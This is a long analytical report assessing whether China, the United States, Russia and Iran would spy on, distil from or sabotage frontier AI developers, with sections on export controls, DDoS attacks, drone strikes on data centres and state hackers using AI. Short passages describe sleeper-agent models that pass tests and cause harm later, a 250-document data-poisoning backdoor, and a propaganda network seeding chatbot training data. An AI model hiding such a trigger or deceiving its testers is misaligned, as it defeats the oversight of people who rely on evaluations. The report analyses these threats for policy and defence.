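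American penalties haven't always changed Chinese companies' behaviour. In January 2025 the United States restricted exports to Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, for helping to modernise China's military. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that by mid-2026 the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is one company, and the restrictions weren't a punishment for distillation. But a firm that can't legally buy the best chips may have a stronger reason to distil, and it may be less worried about being caught.

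Diplomacy is another, weaker restraint. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China, in its statement the next day, called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither announcement banned spying on AI companies. The United States still imposed sanctions over the Ding case in October, and when a reporter asked Trump about Chinese espionage in December, he said, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

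A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that ordinary spying wouldn't end the dialogue. Sabotage would be much riskier, because it's the kind of incident the two governments had just set up a channel to handle.

China's own progress in AI both weakens and strengthens its incentive to steal from American companies. The better its models become, the less time it saves by stealing an American one. Its companies also have more to lose from sanctions as they win foreign customers, and Axios reports that American businesses are increasingly choosing cheaper models such as China's Kimi. But good researchers can make better use of a stolen technique, as Soviet physicists did in the 1940s.

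### Whether China would sabotage an American developer

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that Beijing has reason to sabotage American AI developers as well as steal from them. It cites research on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally in tests and cause harm later. The research shows that someone who controls a model's training can produce this behaviour. China could try to plant it in AI that the United States intends for its armed forces or infrastructure, but the article gives no example of China trying to do so.

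Supporters of MAIM argue more generally that any state would sabotage a rival on the verge of a decisive advantage. China's decision would depend on whether its leaders think such an advantage is near. Their public policy gives little sign that they do. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 focus on spreading AI through the economy, and set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. They may have fears that they don't express in public documents, and those fears could grow quickly if American companies automated their own research. But the claim that China's leaders are already frightened enough to attack would need evidence from other sources.

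The best evidence that China might prepare for sabotage comes from outside the AI industry. In February 2024 the NSA and its partners warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had gained lasting access to American critical infrastructure, and judged that it was preparing for destructive attacks in a major crisis or war. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that CISA and agencies in several other countries were still warning about the group in April 2026. China denies involvement.

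The Volt Typhoon case shows that pre-positioning is a realistic concern, but there is no public evidence that the group has used its access to cause a major American outage in peacetime. U.S. agencies found it in sectors such as energy, water and communications, and none of their public warnings identifies a frontier AI developer as a victim.

Peacetime sabotage is a bad choice for China, for reasons that apply less to theft. Chinese companies use Claude and GPT to train their own models, and the state-linked group GTG-1002 used Claude for spying, so an outage would interrupt work that benefits China. Delaying one American developer would also achieve little while others were close behind. If Washington traced the attack to Beijing, China could lose access to American chips or face a much more dangerous confrontation.

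China would have less reason for restraint in a war over Taiwan, because it would already have lost most of the trade it had been protecting. The intrusions into energy networks suggest China might not need to break into an AI developer even then, because the developer's data centres would stop working if they lost power and the backup supply ran out.

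## Assessing the United States

American officials fear that AI will strengthen China's army and hackers. In a press release quoted in PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026), the NSA argued that better Chinese models improve military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States and its allies. Independent research partly supports the claim about hackers. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. The figure comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm that obtained scripts and logs of government-linked hackers using DeepSeek's models. But TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used, and the increase may have had other causes.

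The United States would like to know what Chinese developers have built but not released, whether any of it is for the Chinese military, and how many restricted American chips they have. Published information helps only a little. DeepSeek disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips it said it used. That figure covers one training run and doesn't show how many chips the company has or where it got them.

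In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used H800s it had acquired lawfully. A copy of DeepSeek's purchase records might settle which chips it bought and how.

Huawei interests American agencies for a related reason. It makes the Ascend chips that Chinese developers can use instead of Nvidia's, so its output affects how well American export controls work. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of those controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If that estimate was too low, China's chip shortage was less severe than Washington thought.

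Espionage would answer all these questions. American agencies already know a fair amount about how Chinese companies work. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk, switch routes automatically when an American developer blocks them, and check answers for signs of tampering. American developers' account records could reveal the first two practices. The third is harder to see from outside, so the agencies may have had a source in China, but a reseller or former employee could also have told them.

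### Why the weights are worth so little

The months-gained calculation comes out very differently for the United States, which already has the better models. If Chinese models trail by seven months and American spies steal one on the day of its release, it would be only about as good as an American model released seven months earlier. Even if they stole it three months before release, it would be equivalent to a four-month-old American model.

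Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, went further in September 2026, telling an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). His claim is too strong, because a company can distil a rival's model and also make its own discoveries. But an official who believes that claim has no reason to want the weights of Chinese models.

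DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI also publish the weights of many of their models, so an American agency can download and test those models on its own computers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that they lagged behind American ones.

Theft could still be worthwhile in a few cases. Alibaba has not released the weights of some of its best Qwen models. A version that a developer had adapted for the Chinese army could reveal what the army wants it to do. Techniques for saving computing power may be more valuable than either. If the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%, a technique that saved a tenth of all American use would free 7.4% of the world's capacity, about half of China's total. But DeepSeek describes many of its techniques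 in public papers, which American companies can read.

### Controlling chips instead of attacking companies

Export controls are an easier way for the United States to slow Chinese AI than hacking. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules several times since. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the chip restrictions and never money.

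A cyberattack that disabled all of a developer's chips for a month would reduce its computing for the year by about 8%. A restriction that left it with half the chips it would otherwise have bought would leave it with 50% less computing each year. These figures are illustrative, but no cyberattack on record has disabled a large company's computers for close to a year.

Huawei's history shows that restrictions can do a lot of damage to a company and that the company can recover. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and cut off its supply of advanced chips in 2020. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business to save that business from the same restrictions. By August 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

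Smuggling also weakens export controls. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The government needs intelligence to find smugglers, so export controls are an imperfect substitute for espionage, though a much better one for sabotage.

The United States can also use its chip export controls in negotiations because it can openly relax them, as it did in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200 chip. A government willing to let its rival buy powerful AI chips probably isn't worried enough to sabotage that rival's data centres.

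Other legal measures are available. Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that American lawmakers are considering penalties for Chinese companies that improperly copy American models. If officials mainly fear that a Chinese service will leak their data, they can stop using it. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* notes that NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use DeepSeek.

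### The rule against stealing for American companies

American agencies may not collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. President Obama set this rule in Presidential Policy Directive 28, issued in January 2014 after the leaks by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. President Biden revoked all of the directive except two sections and a classified annex in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022). But he restated the rule the same day in Executive Order 14086, published in the Federal Register as *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022).

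The order still appears to be in force. Hengesbaugh and Feiler wrote in 2025 that the Trump administration had not changed it. An agreement on data transfers between the European Union and the United States depends partly on the order, and Insights Association's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is Still Working Despite SCOTUS Ruling* reports that the agreement remained in effect in 2026. But a president can amend an executive order without Congress's approval. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), European officials worry that American legal commitments may be less reliable than they were.

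Even if the order lasts, it protects Chinese developers very little. American agencies may still collect trade secrets to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. The permitted aims include assessing foreign organisations that are a "current or potential threat" and protecting against foreign military capabilities. An agency could easily argue that DeepSeek's unreleased models and its work for the Chinese army fit those aims. It would have to consider public sources, such as DeepSeek's papers, before hacking the company's servers.

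The order applies only to signals intelligence, which includes intercepted communications and information taken from computers, so it doesn't cover human spies or sabotage. DeepSeek couldn't use the order's complaints procedure, because only individuals can complain, and only about data that came from a country the attorney general has approved.

On paper, then, the American rule and China's 2015 pledge both allow theft for national security. The two governments may differ more in how they use stolen secrets, but outsiders can't easily check. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, wrote in 2000 that the United States had spied on European companies to uncover bribery for contracts. He said it complained to the governments awarding the contracts and did not pass secrets to American companies, but that American bidders sometimes won the contracts as a result of the complaints.

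AI makes the distinction even harder to maintain. If the NSA stole a Chinese training technique to judge how fast China was advancing and then told American developers what to expect, the developers would benefit commercially from a theft carried out for security.

### What retaliation could cost

If the two countries stole each other's models, China would gain more, because American models are better and their developers mostly keep the weights secret. The *Financial Times* has reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may still be vulnerable to state-backed hackers. RMF24's *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA* adds Anthropic's reply that RAND, which made the assessments, had no access to the company's systems. RAND's lack of access is a good reason to treat the assessments as rough, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is secure.

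Fear of retaliation is a stronger reason for the United States to avoid sabotage than to avoid espionage. China already has plenty of reasons to steal from American developers, and leaving DeepSeek alone would not remove them. But there is no public evidence that China has sabotaged an American AI developer, and American sabotage would invite it to start.

It isn't obvious whether the United States or China would lose more if they attacked each other's data centres. An attack that disabled one percentage point of the world's high-end AI capacity would remove either about 1.4% of American capacity or about 7% of Chinese capacity. But American companies probably have more revenue at stake, and the NSA uses American models.

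American technology companies could also lose sales. Reuters reported in 2015 that Cisco, the American network equipment maker, had 60 products on the Chinese government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Snowden's leaks, which came between those dates, gave Beijing a security reason for the change, although Beijing also wanted to support Chinese manufacturers.

### The operation against Huawei

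The clearest evidence that the United States spies on Chinese technology companies comes from NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden. In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* used them to report that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The operation, called Shotgiant, monitored the communications of Huawei's executives. *Der Spiegel* reported that the agency had also obtained a list of 1,400 customers and the source code of some products.

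The NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army. It also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's equipment so that it could spy on other countries that bought the equipment and, if the president ordered, carry out offensive operations. The published documents did not show whether Huawei worked for the army.

A White House spokeswoman said the United States did not pass intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive, and the published documents did not show that the NSA had given Huawei's source code to a competitor. The operation is old, but the reasons for it could also apply to a Chinese AI developer today, especially one with customers in foreign governments.

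China has also accused the United States of stealing for commercial gain. In December 2024 its national computer emergency centre said that it suspected an American intelligence agency of taking trade secrets from two Chinese technology organisations, one of them a materials research institute. The centre didn't name the victims, and no leaked American document has confirmed the accusation.

### The attacks on DeepSeek

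In January 2025, as DeepSeek's R1 model was becoming famous, attackers flooded the company's online service with traffic in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. On 27 January DeepSeek said it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". The disruption lasted several days, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025), and DeepSeek did not say who was responsible.

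Chinese state media pointed to the United States as the source of the attacks on DeepSeek. Yeni Şafak relays a report by the Chinese security company QAX, which described DDoS attacks followed by attempts to guess users' passwords. An expert told China's state broadcaster that all the IP addresses recorded in the attack were American. The BBC could not verify this claim, according to Saudi Gazette's *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (2025).

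NSFOCUS, another Chinese security company, found more varied origins, at least for the DDoS attacks. *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* traced 20% of the attack infrastructure to the United States, 17% to Britain and 9% to Australia. NSFOCUS thought a professional team was responsible because the attackers adjusted quickly when DeepSeek moved its service to a new address.

Professional attackers do not necessarily work for a government. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* reports that the Chinese security firm XLab identified two botnets, or networks of hijacked devices, in the attacks on DeepSeek and concluded that someone had hired them. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man from Oregon with running one of them, RapperBot, as a service for paying customers. If the charge is true,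 an American helped attack DeepSeek, but as a contractor for a customer nobody has publicly identified.

The attacks also look like a poor way to spy. The security company Wiz found in January 2025, the month of the attacks, that DeepSeek had left a database open on the internet, exposing chat records and secret keys. An intelligence agency that wanted DeepSeek's data would have had little reason to draw attention with a flood of traffic. An agency might have wanted the outage itself, but the public evidence doesn't point to the US government any more than to a competitor, an extortionist or a vandal.

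### The National Time Service Center

China's Ministry of State Security made a more detailed accusation on 19 October 2025, saying the NSA had hacked the National Time Service Center, which sets China's standard time and serves the country's power, finance, transport and defence systems. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025), the ministry said the NSA first broke into employees' phones in March 2022 and used stolen passwords in April 2023. It also alleged that the NSA had used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" and tried to get into a key timing system.

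The ministry claimed to have irrefutable evidence, but Fortune (2025) points out that the ministry's announcement included none. China's computer emergency centre published a technical analysis that compared some of the malware with NSA tools leaked in 2017. A resemblance is useful evidence but not conclusive, since other hackers can copy leaked tools.

Ten months later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained that Washington had never responded to the accusation (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*). He was answering a question about American claims of Chinese hacking, and described the intrusion as preparation for possible large-scale destructive attacks. The accusation is plausible, since the NSA has the skill and a timing centre would be a useful target in a war. But it has less support than the American warnings about Volt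 Typhoon, which several governments and private companies backed with technical evidence. It also concerns national infrastructure rather than an AI company, and no prominent Chinese accusation of 2026 alleges that the American government attacked an AI company.

### How willing Washington is to attack

The Trump administration talks openly about offensive cyber operations. Alexei Bulazel, the senior official for cyber policy on the National Security Council, said in May 2025 that he wanted to "destigmatize" them. Two months later Congress provided $1 billion for such operations, with a focus on the Indo-Pacific. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the administration promises to use both offensive and defensive operations to change how adversaries behave.

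Statements like these show a general willingness to attack, but they don't identify AI developers as targets. Mike Waltz came closest in December 2024, when he was Trump's choice for national security adviser. He said the United States should impose harsher consequences on governments and private actors that steal American data. American agencies now accuse six Chinese AI companies of something very similar, but their public response has been to advise American developers on how to protect themselves.

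The United States has disrupted a foreign company before. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda online. President Trump later confirmed the operation. The company was trying to influence American voters at the time, and the outage was brief. A long attack on Alibaba, a large commercial business, would be a much more serious step.

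### Whether to hamper Chinese AI by hacking

Supporters of such an attack could argue that even a short delay would be valuable if American developers were about to automate their research. They could add that China has already taken American capabilities through distillation, so disrupting the companies responsible would be a proportionate response. The first argument depends on the same doubtful premises as MAIM. The second is easier to accept, but it is a better justification for stopping the distillation than for wrecking a company's other work.

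A cyberattack would probably delay China very little. The agencies named six Chinese developers, and disabling one would leave the other five at work. Taking DeepSeek's service offline would affect foreign customers, including American businesses, but hackers and the Chinese army could still run published models on their own computers, even in a war. The attack could also derail the AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026, and the NSA could lose any secret access it had to the company.

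American developers can hamper distillation without hacking anyone by giving suspected distillers worse answers. The three agencies suggest, among other measures, showing less of a model's reasoning and quietly switching the user to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security. A Chinese company that used false accounts would have little basis for complaining about poor answers. But some companies already check for these measures, and a developer that suspected the wrong customer would give an honest user worse answers.

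The government could also target the "transfer stations", the reseller networks that hide where requests come from. In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI obtained court orders to seize domains used by two hacking platforms that they linked to Chinese state hackers. Seizing the resellers' domains the same way would interrupt distillation for a while without touching the Chinese developers' own systems.

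## Assessing Russia

Vladimir Putin used to say that a monopoly in AI would make a country the ruler of the world. In November 2026 he told a Moscow conference that even the newest models don't guarantee superiority, according to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). He may believe this, or he may be playing down a race that Russia is losing.

At the conference, Putin expressed fears about dependence. Kommersant's *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey* lists two: that someone abroad could press a button and make everything stop working, and that models trained on foreign values quietly pass those values on to millions of people. Both are reasons to build Russian models, but sabotaging an American company would not remove either fear. Putin also gave no sign that he expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage soon, which is the main fear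 behind preventive sabotage.

The armed forces have more practical needs. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia has integrated AI best in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. Drones need small models that run on board, so the weights of a huge language model would be of little direct use to them.

### Russian models and chips

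Two companies dominate Russian AI: Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops GigaChat, and Yandex, the internet company behind YandexGPT. Sberbank estimates that they trail the American and Chinese leaders by up to nine months, according to CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions*. The gap is probably larger, and KSAT's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) puts it at years.

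Sberbank has since released GigaChat 4 and published its weights. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* reports that in Sberbank's own tests, the model scored 87 points on general tasks, level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 85 on programming. Sberbank compared it with Chinese models and one from France's Mistral, but with no American models. Yandex has relied on Chinese work more directly. It said in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5.

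Both companies' best supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Yandex says its Chervonenkis supercomputer, which CNA ranks 101st in the world, has 1,592 of them. DeepSeek trained V3 in 57 days on 2,048 chips, each roughly three times as fast as an A100. The same training run would take about 220 days on Chervonenkis.

CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026) cites one manufacturer's estimate that Russian customers spent about 60 billion roubles on AI servers in 2025, and another's estimate of 30 to 40 billion. Even the higher figure is about $700 million for the whole country, not much more than the $500 million that analysts consider a minimum for DeepSeek's hardware alone. The servers assembled in Russia also run on foreign chips.

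Estimates of Russia's data centre capacity vary with what they include. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* gives 1.8 gigawatts, against 50.4 for the United States and 30.9 for China. *В России стремительно растут мощности ЦОД* (2026) reports 5.38 gigawatts including cryptocurrency mining, but forecasts only about 1.1 for commercial data centres by the end of the year. Even the broadest estimate is about a tenth of the American figure, and much of the Russian capacity it includes isn't suitable for training AI.

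In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres, Sberbank's AI centre at Balakovo and a site serving the social network VKontakte. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, though Yandex hasn't said whether the attacks damaged them. Despite his worries about foreign control of technology, Putin signed a decree on 2 November allowing Russian information systems to use foreign computing capacity temporarily if the FSB, the domestic security service, agrees (Vedomosti's *Дмитриев* (2026)).

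### Why stolen weights would do little for Russian AI

The gap between American models and Russia's GigaChat greatly overstates what Russia would gain by stealing one, because Russia's best alternative is a free Chinese model. Stealing an American model on the day of its release might gain Russia three months over that alternative. If Russia had chips for only a tenth of the use it wanted, those three months would be equivalent to about nine days of full use.

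Running a model is expensive too. CNews' *В России зафиксирован почти трехкратный рост стоимости внедрения ИИ* (2026) reports an estimate by the Russian cloud company MWS Cloud that the minimum Nvidia hardware for a leading open model cost 38.8 million roubles on average in summer 2026, up from 13.7 million a year earlier. That hardware can handle one request at a time. MWS Cloud rents out computing, so it has an interest in making ownership look expensive, but a national service would need many such sets.

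Chinese chips would ease the shortage, and Sberbank is negotiating to buy some. MWS Cloud found confirmed ways to run five of the seven models in its 2026 sample on Huawei's Ascend 910B. A thief would have to adapt a stolen American model to those chips without the developer's help.

Stolen training techniques might be more useful than weights to a country with so few chips. But even with a technique that halved the computing required, the DeepSeek run would still take 110 days on Chervonenkis, and Chinese developers publish many of their methods anyway.

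### Models for hackers and propagandists

A shortage of chips matters much less to an intelligence service, which could run a stolen model on a short list of valuable targets.

Russian hackers already use American models. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a group, GTG-20006, that used Claude throughout a spying campaign aimed mainly at Ukraine. The company considered its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments place in Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. One operator spoke Russian, and the targets fitted Russian state interests. This evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect the SVR but does not directly identify it.

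More than 20 organisations appeared in the group's plans, reconnaissance or live operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" them, which is an overstatement because the hackers may only have studied some of them. But the group did steal hundreds of gigabytes of data, which it used AI to extract and organise. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built.

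The theft shows that Russian spies want military AI and can get it from a small supplier. Anthropic doesn't report any attempt by the group to break into its own systems. The group also succeeded using Claude's ordinary models, without the more powerful Mythos.

Anthropic's ability to watch and interrupt the campaign gives the SVR a reason to want a model it can run itself. But a free open-weight model would meet that need, so stealing a closed model is worthwhile only for tasks it does clearly better.

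Russia has even less reason to steal a model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that two Russian influence operations had used its models without attracting much of an audience. Better writing would not have fixed that, and free models already write well enough.

### Spying on companies that serve Western governments

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard had been reading the email of some of the company's senior executives and of employees in its security and legal departments. The intrusion had begun the previous November. In March Microsoft added that the hackers had used information from the emails to access some of its source code and internal systems. In April CISA said the hackers had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies.

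Russia has already broken into Microsoft, which counts as a frontier AI developer because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. But Microsoft is also a major supplier of email and software to governments, which is enough to explain the intrusion. The public accounts don't mention stolen model weights or AI research.

Microsoft said the hackers were at first looking for what it knew about Midnight Blizzard itself. Anthropic now has the same kind of information. A Russian intelligence officer would like to know which accounts Anthropic's investigators have found, which they have missed and what they have told the American government. This motive doesn't depend on Russia having chips, or even on the developer having a particularly good model.

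An AI developer's government customers give Russia another reason to target it. A developer that helps Western officials analyse documents or plan military supplies may hold information about Ukraine that Russia could use immediately. Anthropic says that GTG-20006 also targeted organisations and people connected to American foreign policy, so Russia's interest extends well beyond Ukraine.

### Disrupting Ukraine's supporters

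The best precedent for a Russian attack on an AI developer is the 2022 attack on Viasat, an American satellite company whose network the Ukrainian military used. The attack disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe on 24 February, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May. The attack shows that Moscow will disrupt a foreign supplier when Ukraine's forces depend on it.

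In June 2017, hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The American drug maker Merck suffered heavy losses, and the malware even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to the Russian military, but Moscow denied responsibility.

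NotPetya is good evidence that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, will risk enormous damage to bystanders, but little evidence that Russia would target a Western AI company, since the attackers started with Ukrainian software. An AI developer with a Ukrainian office or supplier could still lose its systems in a similar attack, even if nobody in Moscow was interested in AI.

The attacker's identity can help an analyst judge what an intrusion is for. The SVR mostly spies. The GRU spies too, but it has also carried out Russia's best-known destructive attacks, so finding it inside a developer's network would be a stronger warning of disruption than finding the SVR there.

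Data centres are already targets in this war. KSAT reports that Russia struck several in Ukraine shortly before Ukraine's October attacks, and that Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries. A cloud company holding that data is a more obvious target than an AI developer, though some companies provide cloud services and also develop AI.

Among European developers, Mistral has the clearest military connection. In 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German company that supplies attack drones to Ukraine. Russia would have good reason to spy on this work. Taking Mistral's public service offline would achieve much less, because a drone running a Mistral model on board would keep working. Russia would have more reason to attempt disruption if Ukrainian commanders came to rely on a model running in a data centre.

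ITPro's *CRINK attacks* quotes a former British military intelligence officer who considers Russia the most immediate threat of catastrophic disruption to infrastructure, but singles out China-backed hackers as a danger to AI developers. This is one person's opinion, though the public record supports it.

### Stealing to trade or to leak

Russia could steal a model for someone else to use. China has far more computing capacity than Russia and makes chips that Sberbank wants to buy, so trading a stolen model for chips would make economic sense. There is no public evidence that Russia has offered such a trade.

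China would have reasons to refuse or pay little. Its companies can distil released models, and its own spies may be able to steal unreleased ones. It would also have to check that Russia hadn't tampered with the weights. An unreleased model would be worth the most, but only for a few months, so the two governments would have to agree quickly. By selling, Russia would also be helping a much stronger neighbour on which it already depends.

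Russia would not need a buyer if it leaked the weights to harm the developer. It has used stolen material this way before. According to American prosecutors, GRU officers hacked the Democratic Party in 2016 and released its emails during the presidential campaign. Russia would also lose less than China by giving up exclusive possession of a model, since it has so few chips to run one on.

But Russia couldn't control who used a leaked model. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Nobody has publicly proved who was behind the group, though many analysts suspected Russia. The makers of NotPetya used one of the tools, and so did the makers of WannaCry, malware that the United States attributed to North Korea. WannaCry infected about 1,000 computers at Russia's interior ministry. A leaked frontier model would likewise be available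 to Ukrainian hackers.

### Planting propaganda for models to learn

Russia can try to influence a developer's models without breaking into its systems. Language models learn from text on the internet, and many chatbots also search the web before answering. Anyone who publishes enough material can try to affect both what the models learn and what the searches find.

The main example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. By one estimate, the network published 3.6 million articles that year. Few people visit the sites, so researchers suspect that it publishes partly for machines. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who spreads Russian propaganda, said in January 2025 that promoting Russian narratives could change AI worldwide.

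Tests of how well this works have produced different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of answers, while 8% cited a Pravda site. Its researchers thought the chatbots drew on the network mainly when better sources offered little information on a subject.

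The two results are compatible if the network works best on obscure claims. Neither test shows how much of the effect came from training. If a chatbot found a Pravda article through a web search, the developer can block the site without retraining the model.

Researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed in October 2025 that 250 documents planted in a language model's training data could make it produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Planting a rare trigger is also easier than changing a model's answers about a war, because thousands of other documents describe the war too.

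Still, the technique is cheap, easy to deny and legal in many places. Putin's warning about foreign values suggests that he takes this kind of influence seriously, though it isn't evidence that he ordered the network's activity. If Russia's aim is to change what foreign chatbots tell their users, publishing articles is a far better choice than breaking into a training run.

### What Russia could still lose

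Years of sanctions have left the West with fewer new penalties to threaten. Russia already can't buy advanced chips openly. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist quoted by CNA, says importers get equipment through indirect routes at high cost. Washington could still try to close those routes, and Russia needs them more after the attacks on its data centres.

Moscow also has reason to protect its relations with Washington. In October 2026 President Trump agreed with Putin to import Russian diesel, according to KSAT. A destructive attack on an American AI company would make that deal hard to defend and reduce Russia's chances of wider sanctions relief.

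The deal probably does little to restrain spying. In September, Anthropic published a report on GTG-20006 that covered the group's interest in people connected to American foreign policy. Trump made the deal a few weeks later, so the SVR could reasonably conclude that getting caught spying has only minor consequences.

European developers have less of this protection. An attack on Mistral would risk less damage to Russia's relations with Washington than an attack on OpenAI would, and Moscow's relations with most European governments are already terrible. But European governments could respond by sending Ukraine more weapons, and France has nuclear weapons of its own.

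Russia would also be vulnerable if the two sides began attacking each other's data centres. KSAT reports that Yandex had practised for the loss of one of its six centres, but three were hit within four days. Payments, taxis and online orders failed along with its AI services. A retaliatory cyberattack on the remaining centres could disrupt daily life in Russia, even though the country has little frontier AI to lose.

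## Assessing Iran

Iran is the only one of the five states known to have damaged data centres belonging to an American frontier AI developer. In March 2026 its drones hit Gulf data centres owned by Amazon, which trains its own models and rents computing to other companies. Iran was at war with the United States and Israel at the time, so the strikes are weaker evidence of what it would do in peacetime than in wartime.

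### The war in brief

The war began on 28 February 2026 with a US-Israeli attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (Fortune, 2026). In 40 days of fighting, Iran hit military, energy and civilian sites in 12 countries, according to Style Magazine's *Iran supreme leader’s adviser says talks deadlocked over $24 billion*. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. AFP's *‘Break the blockade’* reports that the United States responded by blockading Iranian ports after talks in April produced no settlement.

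A ceasefire in June soon collapsed. Iran fired on tankers it accused of breaching the deal, and on 14 July the United States restored the blockade, according to AP's *US restores blockade on Iran after its attacks on ships* (2026).

By early December the two sides had not returned to full-scale fighting, but the war was not over. American forces still occasionally struck Iranian targets, and attackers hit at least 19 ships in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November. President Trump said he no longer needed an agreement (CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*). On 4 December he said new Israeli strikes would "make sense", while Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, called Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable (CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

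### Why Iran attacks data centres

Iran can't defeat the United States militarily, so it tries to make the war too expensive to continue. In *Iran is ready for a long war with the US*, Pleitgen and Otto report an interview with Kamal Kharazi, an adviser to the supreme leader's office, who said that only economic pain would end the war. He suggested that Iran would keep attacking Gulf countries so that they would press Trump to back down.

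Data centres suit that strategy because they are expensive, hard to protect and within range of cheap drones. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. IBTimes UK's *Iran Claims Oracle Strike in UAE as Dubai Attack Fears Escalate* reports that on 31 March the Guards also named 18 American companies as "legitimate targets", among them Meta, Apple and Boeing.

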